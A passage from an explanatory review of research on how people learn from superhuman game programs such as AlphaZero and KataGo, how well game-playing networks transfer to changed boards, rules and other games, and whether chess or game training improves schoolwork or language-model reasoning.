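Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so it is hard to know why the grandmasters improved. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for them, or they may have got used to the format. After studying several examples in which AlphaZero does not play the natural attacking move, a grandmaster might also avoid that move in the next puzzle without understanding the concept. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If that group had improved just as much, the concepts would not explain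 the gain.

The scores also measure how often players chose the same move as AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choice is usually a good guide to the best move, but a player who found an equally good alternative would get no credit.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because the concepts are hard to describe. The researchers say the concept behind the queen retreat is roughly about manoeuvres that span the board, but they warn that any label oversimplifies. They mapped how the new concepts relate to ones that already have names, and found that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

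The study is good evidence that strong players can follow some of AlphaZero's unusual plans, but weaker evidence that each direction in the network corresponds to one idea that the players then applied. The researchers chose grandmasters because they can pick up a pattern from examples without an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether less expert players could learn the same way.

### Seventy years of professional Go moves

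Go players have been learning from programs outside the laboratory since 2016, and their games show the effect. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because people seem to learn most from programs in that stage.

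To measure the quality of a move, the researchers had KataGo estimate the player's chance of winning after it and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A smaller gap means a better move. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves up to that point different from every earlier game in the collection. Their novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

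The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, even though the growing collection of old games makes it harder to play something new.

The researchers then compared the first move in each game that departed from known play with all the other moves. Before the programs arrived, professionals' new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than their other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs arrived, new moves scored 1.11 points higher than before and other moves 0.60 points higher, reducing the difference to 0.09.

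Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. Their figures are consistent with this, but new moves were still slightly worse on average than other moves. The programs may instead have taught players which new moves were good.

Other evidence makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a paper on how AI has changed elite play, summarises some of it. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that move quality was fairly stable until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher within two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In a separate natural experiment,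 Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

All of this evidence relies on a program to judge people who train with programs, so its mistakes and theirs are no longer independent. If KataGo misjudged some opening, players who copied its mistake would appear to improve. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because KataGo is far stronger than the players it assesses.

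### Principles or memorised moves

Players could improve by copying the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways, first by removing every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had improved too, which memorising the best move can't explain.

They also found that move quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had followed a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could not have memorised the best move for the exact position. Players also improved on moves made just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence should no longer apply.

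These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a player learns one best move for each whole-board position. They are less effective at ruling out memorised local patterns. A whole-board position can be new and still contain a corner that both players have memorised, like the joseki in Shin Jinseo's second game. A player who studies with KataGo also sees its second and third choices and its answers to common mistakes, so a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, or follows an opponent's deviation, could still come from memory.

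Players have probably learned both general strategies and narrow patterns from the programs. They would have struggled to improve in so many unfamiliar positions without learning something general, such as when to delay a move in the corner. But we can't tell from these records what general lessons they learned, or how much of the improvement those lessons explain.

### More new sequences, fewer patterns

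Professionals now depart from established sequences of moves earlier, but their play also increasingly resembles the programs'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared each move in human games from the last 300 years with the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had been growing over time, and it rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Players couldn't have copied programs that didn't yet exist, so before 2017 they were apparently finding some of the same moves on their own.

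*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites further work that found players converging on fewer patterns, and a study in which professional openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then settled down. Such studies can draw on many games. For example, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* uses 31,559 games that 1,852 people played between 2016 and 2024.

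This result is compatible with the rise in novelty because the novelty index measures whether the sequence of moves on the whole board has occurred before. Players could use fewer patterns in each corner and still produce new sequences by combining them differently or playing them in another order. For example, if professionals gave up half their joseki but switched between corners more freely, as KataGo does, their games would contain fewer patterns but more new sequences.

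Players' convergence on particular patterns looks more like copying than learning principles, because players who had absorbed only a general idea might apply it in different ways. But the patterns could also be better, in which case players who understood the game well would arrive at them too.

### Positions in which everything is connected

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change that no list of openings would show. They measured strategic tension, the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on others, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position they proceed as follows:

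1. KataGo gives every point a number between −1 and +1, its forecast of which player will end up controlling it.
2. The researchers divide the board into groups and contested zones, which are empty areas where the forecast is unclear.
3. They add a stone for the player to move at a random empty point, and record how much the forecast changes for each group and zone. They repeat this many times.
4. They link groups to one another and to zones. A link is strong if the forecasts for both ends tend to change together.

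The strength of the link between two areas i and j is

w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δᵢ · Δⱼ| · √(Eᵢ · Eⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between the areas and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills, so distant links count for less, especially late in the game. Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in the forecast. For a link between two groups, E is 1 divided by the group's liberties, which gives more weight to groups close to capture. For a link between a group and a zone, the formula gives more weight to groups with many liberties and to larger zones. The 19 is the width of the board.

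Tension is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table that contains all these links. It rises when many areas depend on one another at once. For four groups whose links all have strength w, λ₁ is w if the groups form two separate pairs and 3w if each group is linked to all the others. A player can deal with each pair separately in the first case, but any move may affect all four groups in the second.

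For each period, the researchers averaged λ₁ at each of the first 200 moves and added up the averages. The total rose between 1980 and 2026, and the fitted trend accounts for about 64% of the variation (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). If the trend is a straight line, these figures imply only about a dozen data points, so each point probably covers several years.

Tension in professional Go games began to rise before AlphaGo. It was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, started to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. The researchers connect the start of the rise with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone (around 2006). But those programs were far below professional level, so it is unclear what professionals would have learned from them. Something else in professional play may have started the rise, and stronger programs may then have sped it up.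 Anyone who compared only games from before and after 2016 would wrongly credit AlphaGo with all of it.

Among people, tension falls as skill increases, because beginners start many local fights and leave them unresolved. Random moves produce the highest tension for most of the game. More tension therefore does not mean better play, and the rise in professionals' tension is interesting only if it comes from something other than disorder.

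The researchers offer some evidence that it does. When they plotted games by the distance between moves and the number of captures, modern professionals' games appeared close to those of the neural programs and away from novice and random games. The increase in tension also doesn't seem to come from imitating where programs put their stones. In tournaments between different programs, the programs play farther from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals do, but professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures since 2016. Artificial games that reproduced the tournament programs' spatial patterns without look-ahead had much lower tension than the programs' real games, so the tension must depend on how the moves work together.

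This fits the idea that professionals learned to leave more of the board unsettled, which would be a general principle rather than a specific sequence of moves. They have not fully mastered it. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of the tournament programs seem to stay low.

The measurements come from KataGo, however, which is also one of the programs that professionals now study. Its forecast of who will control each point determines both the contested zones and the strength of the links. The researchers checked the forecasts against Leela Zero's and found that tension was stable across different amounts of search. These checks make it less likely that the result reflects a quirk of KataGo, but Leela Zero learned in much the same way and is also vulnerable to ring attacks. A measure that didn't rely on such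 a network would be more convincing.

### Strategies written as rules

Professionals can learn from a program's games without stating what they learned. A more direct approach is to write strategies as short rules that anyone can read. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) took seven patterns from PAL, a 1992 system that learns logical rules from examples. They turned each into a rule that recognises certain positions and suggests moves. A rule for forks, for instance, suggests a move after which one piece attacks both the opponent's king and another piece.

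The researchers applied the rules to 325,830 positions from online games and compared the suggested moves with the best moves according to two engines, Stockfish and the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. Both engines looked only one move ahead. The error of each suggestion is the difference between the engine's evaluations of its own best move and the suggested move. They added up the errors of up to three suggestions per position, counting the second at 63% and the third at 50%, and averaged the totals over positions. A lower score means the suggestions are closer to the engine's choices.

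| What the suggested move does | Positions where the rule applies | Score against Stockfish | Score against Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Gives check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Forks the king and another piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Uncovers a check from another piece | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Uncovers a threat from another piece | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Checks the king to expose a piece behind it | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
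| Pins a piece to the king | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

All seven rules did worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluations, but five did better than random moves by Maia's. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play. The rules probably scored poorly partly because they omit the conditions that make a tactic work. A check is often a bad move if the opponent can capture the checking piece, and a fork achieves little if the forking piece is lost. A strong player learns these exceptions along with the pattern, but adding each one to a written rule makes the rule longer.

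In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) had a computer learn new rules for choosing chess moves from 1,297 moves played by beginners. On 100 further moves, measured with Stockfish, the rules imitated beginners better than random play did. Random play is a weak baseline, and rules learned from beginners could hardly have contained anything that beginners don't already do. The PAL patterns did not come from a superhuman program either, so the weakness of both sets provides little evidence about whether someone could write down AlphaZero's strategy.

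Readable programs do better on simpler tasks. In the same paper, the researchers trained a transformer to write short programs that steer an agent around a small grid, with instructions such as "while the way ahead is clear, move". Out of a maximum of 1.1, its best programs scored 1.1 for climbing stairs and 1.0 for finding the way through a random maze, but only 0.23 for cleaning a house. The researchers left for future work the question of whether people who read such strategies play any better.

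## Whether a trained network can play a changed game or a different one

Someone who has learned Go on a 19-by-19 board can play sensibly on a 13-by-13 board straight away. To find out how far a network's knowledge extends, researchers have to test the trained network on the changed game before training it any further. Training a new network for the smaller board would only show that the training procedure works there too.

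### One method, many networks

For its best-known results, DeepMind used the same training method on several games but trained a separate network for each, as with AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. MuZero, introduced in 2019, extended the method to 57 Atari video games, again with a separate network for each. It learns to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search doesn't need the rules.

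Researchers often train a new network even for a small rule change. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a team trained AlphaZero separately for classical chess and each of nine variants, including one that only bans castling. This suited their aim of seeing what good play would look like under each set of rules, but it doesn't show how well a network trained on classical chess would play without castling.

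### Why a Go network can't take in a chess position

A network's input and output have fixed shapes, and people usually need knowledge of the particular game to choose them, according to *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (2021). AlphaGo Zero's network takes 19 by 19 grids of numbers that mark black and white stones. A chess position does not fit this input, because a chessboard has 8 by 8 squares and no grid records that a piece is a knight.

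A Go network's output doesn't fit chess either. A Go move is a single point or a pass, so AlphaGo Zero's policy network gives 362 probabilities. A chess move needs a starting square and a destination, and AlphaZero's chess policy has 4,672 entries. A Go network therefore can't play chess because of its design, and this isn't evidence about how general its knowledge of Go is.

A change of board size is easier to handle. In a network built from local filters, most layers apply the same rule at every point, so they work on a board of any size. AlphaGo Zero's last layers have separate weights for each point, which ties the network to one size. KataGo's design avoids such layers, so one network can train on many sizes. Its recent training used boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, according to Tseng and colleagues.

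Before KataGo, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2018) trained a Hex network on one board size, using only parts that do not depend on size. It played well on smaller and larger boards without retraining.

### KataGo on boards larger than any it trained on

KataGo's networks can play on boards larger than those used in their training. *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, a forum post announcing a version of the program for boards up to 29 by 29, reports that the existing networks seemed to work fairly well on them. A 25-by-25 board has 73% more points than a 19-by-19 one, so KataGo can't be relying on memorised whole-board positions. Its judgements of local fights and territory evidently still work on larger boards.

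The networks stop working on large enough boards. According to the forum post, their outputs become absurd on boards of about 40 by 40 and above. The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's website reports that the official networks already behave nonsensically on boards with sides in the 30s. Neither source gives error rates, and the two may refer to different networks. A human player would find a 35-by-35 game exhausting but would still know how to surround territory.

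More training can extend the range of board sizes a network plays well. A developer called Friday9i started from KataGo's official networks and continued self-play on large boards from late 2023. By the estimate on the project's website, the resulting network, released in May 2025, is many hundreds of Elo points stronger than the official ones on boards with sides in the high 20s and wins almost every game against them on boards with sides in the 30s. However, in *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, Friday9i reports occasional scoring errors, particularly on boards larger than 40 by 40.

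The website also offers a network that trained only on boards up to 15 by 15, many of them far from square. The project's untested estimate is that on a 19 by 19 board this network would be weak for a program, but possibly still very strong by the standards of human amateurs.

Specialised training can also erase what a network learned earlier. KataGo's developers spent months training one network exclusively on 9-by-9 positions, which made it one of their best at that size. It still runs on a 19-by-19 board, but according to the KataGo release notes, its evaluations there have become less accurate and it seems to have lost some important joseki. The network has a limited number of weights, and this training did not reward it for retaining what it had learned about larger boards.

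### Chess with shuffled or altered armies

Chess960 keeps the board, the pieces and nearly all the rules of chess, so a chess network can process its positions without modification. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* tested a small version of its chess transformer, with 9 million weights, at Chess960 on Lichess. The network had a blitz rating of 2,054 in standard chess but 1,539 in Chess960, where it played against other programs. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough measure of how much weaker the network was at Chess960.

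Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, went much further from ordinary chess. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions from Lichess games. Before training, they removed every position whose pieces could only have come from promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They also left the network free to choose illegal moves, to test whether it had learned the rules.

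This network is far from superhuman. Its rating for very fast games on Lichess was about 1,550, higher than the ratings of roughly half the players there. The results therefore concern what such networks can learn in general, not what a program like Leela Chess Zero has learned.

The table shows how often the network's move was legal, how often it matched Stockfish's first choice, and how often it was among Stockfish's ten best.

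| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with pieces from promotion | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
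| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The rules the network learned carry over well to unfamiliar positions. It was never trained on a board with three queens, yet it nearly always moved them legally. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, all four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which can't move if that would expose its own king. There were 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so the network usually handled pins correctly too.

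The network's ability to choose good moves carried over less well. In the puzzles, which usually have one clearly best move, it did almost as well as before. In the other positions with promoted pieces, it found one of Stockfish's ten best moves only about half as often as in ordinary positions. With a board full of knights, it could still make legal moves but showed almost no ability to choose good ones.

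The 88.8% for Chess960 starting positions is only slightly better than guessing among the moves that the network and Stockfish considered playing. Mészáros and colleagues point out that only pawns and knights can move at the start, and that neither Stockfish nor the network ever advanced a pawn by one square. This leaves at most 12 moves, so a random choice among them would be in the top ten at least 83% of the time. The network matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, which is more informative because guessing would match it only about 8% of the time.

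#### Whole games

The researchers also had the network play tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess, about 115 Elo points ahead of the level-2 version, but fifth in Chess960, about 124 points behind that version. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game, so the network's losses can't be due to mistakes in those moves. The network seems to have still chosen worse moves in the middlegames that follow from unfamiliar starting positions.

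Against the mixture of people and programs on Lichess, the network's Chess960 rating was 1,571, about the same as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so they get worse along with the network, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. The network ranked slightly lower among Chess960 players, ahead of 43% of them, compared with 48.5% in standard chess.

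The variant least like ordinary chess was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in the tournament. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but the full results show that this is the total for both colours.) The network could have won these few games without understanding the new goal, because capturing undefended pawns is usually good in ordinary chess too.

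### Moving networks between board games

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, ran the broadest set of experiments on AlphaZero-style networks. They used Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in a common language and turns each one into the same kinds of grid. Their procedure was as follows:

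1. Train a network on one game for 20 hours by self-play.
2. Match its input and output grids to those of a second game. A grid for Black's stones in Go, for instance, matches a grid for Black's stones in Hex. When the pieces have different names, a program looks for the most similar description of how they move.
3. Copy the weights across, and have the network play 300 games in the second game against a network that trained on that game for 20 hours. Both use search.
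4. Train the moved network on the second game for another 20 hours and repeat the match.

The matching in step 2 handles incompatible inputs, but it relies on rules that people wrote. It also works poorly between games where players place pieces and games where they move them. A network trained to move pieces has learned almost nothing usable in a game like Go, because its outputs describe a kind of move that Go doesn't have.

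The table gives examples from across the range of results. A score of 50% after retraining means the earlier training neither helped nor hurt.

| Trained on | Moved to | Wins before retraining | Wins after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 by 9 | Hex, 19 by 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 by 19 | Hex, 9 by 9 | 0% | 48% |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | Hex with the goal reversed, 11 by 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Breakthrough, 8-by-8 squares | Breakthrough, 10-by-10 squares | 77% | 93% |
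| Breakthrough, 8-by-8 squares | Breakthrough, medium hexagonal board | 0% | 41% |
| Minishogi (5 by 5) | Shogi (9 by 9) | 97% | 87% |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row, two stones a turn) | 37% | 95% |
| Diagonal Hex, 9 by 9 | Hex, 13 by 13 | 0% | 100% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 by 13 | Hex, 13 by 13 | 0% | 0% |

Networks moved to a larger board often beat networks trained on that board without further training, sometimes winning every game. This is partly because their opponents were weak. Games on large boards last longer and need more computation, so a network trained for 20 hours on a 19-by-19 board had learned from far fewer games. In Hex, the 19-by-19 network lost every game on its own board to the 13-by-13 network. These results suggest that starting training on a small board is useful in practice, but they don't show that the moved networks played well.

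Networks trained on one game usually won close to 0% of the time when they played a different game without retraining. The main exception was the transfer from minishogi to shogi, which are closely related games.

Some of these failures were unavoidable. In reversed Hex, a player loses by connecting their two edges. The network's input shows the board but not the goal, so a network trained on ordinary Hex cannot detect that a position it rates highly is now lost. A human player would be told the new rule before the game. The search applies the new rule, but it can identify a win or loss only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. Before that, it depends on the misleading value network.

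After retraining, this network won 98% of its games against one that had trained only on reversed Hex. Much of what it had learned about connections apparently remained useful after it adjusted to the opposite goal. However, the comparison somewhat favours it because it had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20.

Earlier training sometimes made a network worse even after retraining, which researchers call negative transfer. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections towards a win, while ordinary Hex counts only direct ones. A network first trained on 13-by-13 Diagonal Hex lost every game of 13-by-13 Hex after 20 hours of retraining. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules may differ too much, or that the value network had adapted to draws, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

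A network trained on 9-by-9 Diagonal Hex, then moved to the same 13-by-13 Hex board and retrained, won every game, so the difference in rules can't fully explain the harm. The harm must also depend on what the network had learned on its particular board.

### Shifted Breakout and generated levels

Video games provided some early, much-quoted evidence of poor transfer. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, then a leading learning agent, on the standard game and tested it on altered versions without further training. One A3C agent saw only the image, and another also received information about the objects in it.

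"Schema Networks: Zero-shot Transfer with a Generative Causal Model of Intuitive Physics" compares A3C with the method it introduces, Schema Networks, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses those rules to plan. For example, it might learn that a ball reverses direction when it hits the paddle.

| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
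|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The results fit the view that A3C had learned which movements tend to score on familiar screens, not how the paddle controls the ball. But Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much of its skill it lost. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, very few for such an agent, and may not have been good at the original game. Schema Networks also had an advantage, because a separate system gave them the position of every object.

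Later researchers asked whether more varied training would solve the problem. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates as many levels as needed. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but some remained even with 16,000. The team extended the test to 16 games in its Procgen benchmark and again found that agents could need thousands of levels to do well on new ones.

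Variety in training helps only with the features that vary. When agents were trained on CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved it, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they had learned to run right rather than to collect the coin.

New levels also change a game less than new rules do. In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) criticize popular benchmarks such as Atari and Procgen for their limited variety, which is one reason they test transfer on board games.

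### Agents trained on many games

A single network can learn several board games if its input identifies the game. *Comparison of AlphaZero with Global-Pooling vs. AlphaZero* describes a network trained jointly on Connect Four, Gomoku and Othello. Its input includes an extra grid for each game, filled with ones if that game is being played and zeros otherwise. Such a network may share knowledge between the three games, but it cannot represent a fourth.

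Agents that see the screen and use ordinary game controls don't have this limitation. In November 2025, DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which combines the Gemini language model with training on a range of 3D video games. It completed tasks more often than its predecessor in games it had not been trained to play, including a research version of Minecraft. It still struggled with long tasks. Gemini's training data presumably included a lot of text about Minecraft, so that game was not entirely new to it.

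NitroGen, a network from researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. Its developers report that, after a little training on a game it had not seen, it completed up to 52% more tasks than a similar network trained from scratch. This best-case figure measures how much the earlier training helped it learn a new game, not whether it could play one immediately.

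Neither agent is superhuman, and neither plays board games nearly as precisely as KataGo. But they show that training on many games can help with an unseen one. AlphaZero could not show this because it used a separate network for each of its three games.

### Whether skill at a game shows general ability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AlphaZero's success is weaker evidence of general learning than it seems. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he disputes that such programs learn from a blank slate. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, a tree search and a network suited to grids, all of which fit board games unusually well. He thinks more general systems will need more built-in structure, such as ways to represent objects and causes. In another essay that year, he cited the Breakout results as evidence that learning agents of this kind pick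 up superficial patterns.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at one fixed task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge, so that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A chess tablebase is an extreme example, because it plays its endgames perfectly but can't learn anything.

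The Breakout experiment supports Marcus most directly. Schema Networks, which have objects and causes built in, handled changes that A3C did not. Giving A3C information about objects clearly helped with the shifted paddle and the juggling but not with the other two changes, so how the system learned seems to have mattered too. KataGo's play on large boards also supports part of his argument, since it depends on a network that people designed to apply the same rules at every point.

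Chollet's argument is about how much new experience a system needs after a change, so the experiments with retraining are more relevant to it. The network retrained on reversed Hex benefited a lot from its earlier training, which is some evidence of efficient learning. But it needed 20 hours of self-play on several processors to adjust to a change that can be explained in one sentence. None of these studies gave people the same task, so they don't measure the difference in efficiency between people and networks.

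A defender of the programs can reply that the problem is narrow training rather than the kind of learner. On this view, training on one game with one set of rules does not reward a network for learning anything that would still work after a change. People who adapt easily to a new board game have usually played many others. CoinRun supports this reply because agents of the same design did better on new levels after training on more levels. KataGo also supports it, since it trained on 13 square board sizes and can apply what it learned to several more.

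The reply also explains why many of the failures are weak evidence against the learners themselves. Soemers and colleagues trained each network on a single variant before transferring it, and the chess transformers had trained only on standard chess. That training didn't require the networks to distinguish features common to all board games from features of the game they trained on.

But varied training has not always been enough. KataGo still usually lost to new ring attacks after training on earlier ones, and the seven-heap Nim program failed despite being trained on a wide range of positions. In both cases, though, the variety was within a single game.

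A better test would be to train one network on hundreds of rule variants, with the current rules described in its input, and then give it rules it had never seen. If it played well without retraining, narrow training would have been the main obstacle. If it needed long retraining for each new rule, Marcus's case for a different kind of learner would be stronger. Ludii already supplies the games for this, but Soemers and colleagues' networks receive no description of the rules.

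## Whether skill from games carries over to other tasks

Moving a network from one board game to another is a fairly mild test, because both tasks are games. Getting skill at a game to help with something like mathematics is harder. Psychologists have studied this question in people for over a century. They call it near transfer when a skill helps with a closely related task, and far transfer when it helps with a task that shares little with the original. For example, a chess player who quickly becomes good at Chess960 shows near transfer, while a child whose arithmetic improved because of chess lessons would show far transfer.

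### Chess lessons and schoolwork

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability. People who do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing, so the difference doesn't show that chess makes people cleverer. To test whether it does, researchers teach chess to one group of children and compare them with a group that has no chess lessons.

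*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies of chess instruction with 5,221 young people. On average, those who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, which would put a typical chess learner above about 63% of that group. The effect was 0.38 for mathematics, 0.33 for cognitive skills and 0.25 for reading.

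These figures may overstate the benefit of chess, because most of the studies compared chess lessons with no extra activity. Children may try harder on the final test because they enjoyed doing something new, or because they expect the lessons to have helped. Researchers can control for this by giving the comparison group another engaging activity, making it an active control group. Only one of the chess studies did so, and it found an effect of just 0.10. Sala and Gobet therefore also looked at music lessons and at exercises for working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time), where more studies had active controls.

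| Training | No extra activity for the comparison group | Another activity for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 (average of all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The effects of music and working memory training on other skills almost disappear when studies use active controls. But working memory training still improved children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations. Such limited transfer is what we would expect if expertise consists largely of patterns specific to one field, such as the chunks that chess players remember.

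*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports two experiments that compared learning chess with learning another board game, draughts in the first and Go in the second. In neither experiment did the children who learned chess do significantly better at mathematical problems. The second experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### The case for chess in schools

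Supporters of chess lessons argue that chess and mathematics have more in common than the term "far transfer" suggests. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites Berkman's argument that analysing a chess position is much like solving a mathematical problem. Players calculate, use coordinates and work with rows, columns and diagonals. If the two share enough of these elements, some transfer between them would be unsurprising.

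Another argument is that chess strengthens general abilities that mathematics also needs. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* credits the psychologist William Bart with suggesting that chess exercises working memory, concentration and the ability to solve new problems. However, in well-controlled studies, training working memory directly has little effect on other skills, so it would be odd if chess achieved more by exercising working memory. Bart himself concluded in *On the effect of chess training on scholastic achievement* (2014) that chess training "tends not to provide educational benefits".

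Supporters can also point out that longer courses seem to work better. ChessBase's *Chess instruction in schools* reports an effect of 0.43 for courses of more than 25 hours. But longer courses also give children more attention and more reason to expect improvement, and almost none of these studies had an active control group.

How teachers present the game may matter too. Blanch (2022) cites a study in which chess improved mathematical problem-solving only when the lessons included general methods for solving chess problems. The children may have transferred those methods rather than their skill at chess. Blanch also criticises the field's weak experimental designs and heavy reliance on tests of statistical significance, and suggests that schools might teach chess whether or not it improves other results.

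Better experiments may still find a small benefit, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that becoming very good at chess will make someone noticeably better at mathematics.

### Language models that train on games

Unlike a child or a Go program, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including mathematics, before it plays its first game. Several teams have trained such models on simple games and then tested them on mathematics and other reasoning problems. They report much larger gains than the chess lessons produced.

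*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses three games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. A single model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and is rewarded only for the result of the game. Training makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning and moves that led to a better result than usual for that side.

Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. As a control, the researchers trained another copy to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, and that copy averaged 39.7%. Training against random opponents did not help. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to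 43.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require a variety of games.

Liu and colleagues think that by playing the games, the model learned habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. For example, a Kuhn poker player with a jack who faces a bet can consider the two options separately. Folding loses one chip, while calling loses two, because the jack is the lowest card. Late in training, this case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematical solutions that the researchers examined. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. Another language model did the classifying. Finding the same habit in both places also doesn't prove that playing the games caused it.

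In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. In the first, based on the video game Snake, the model saw a board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the second, called Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned 90 or 180 degrees.

After the model trained on both games, its average on three tests of visual mathematics rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. The model improved much more on geometry, from 44.8% to 57.1%, and on questions about scenes of simple 3D objects, from 54.9% to 81.7%. Snake seemed to help more with coordinates, and Rotation with angles and lengths.

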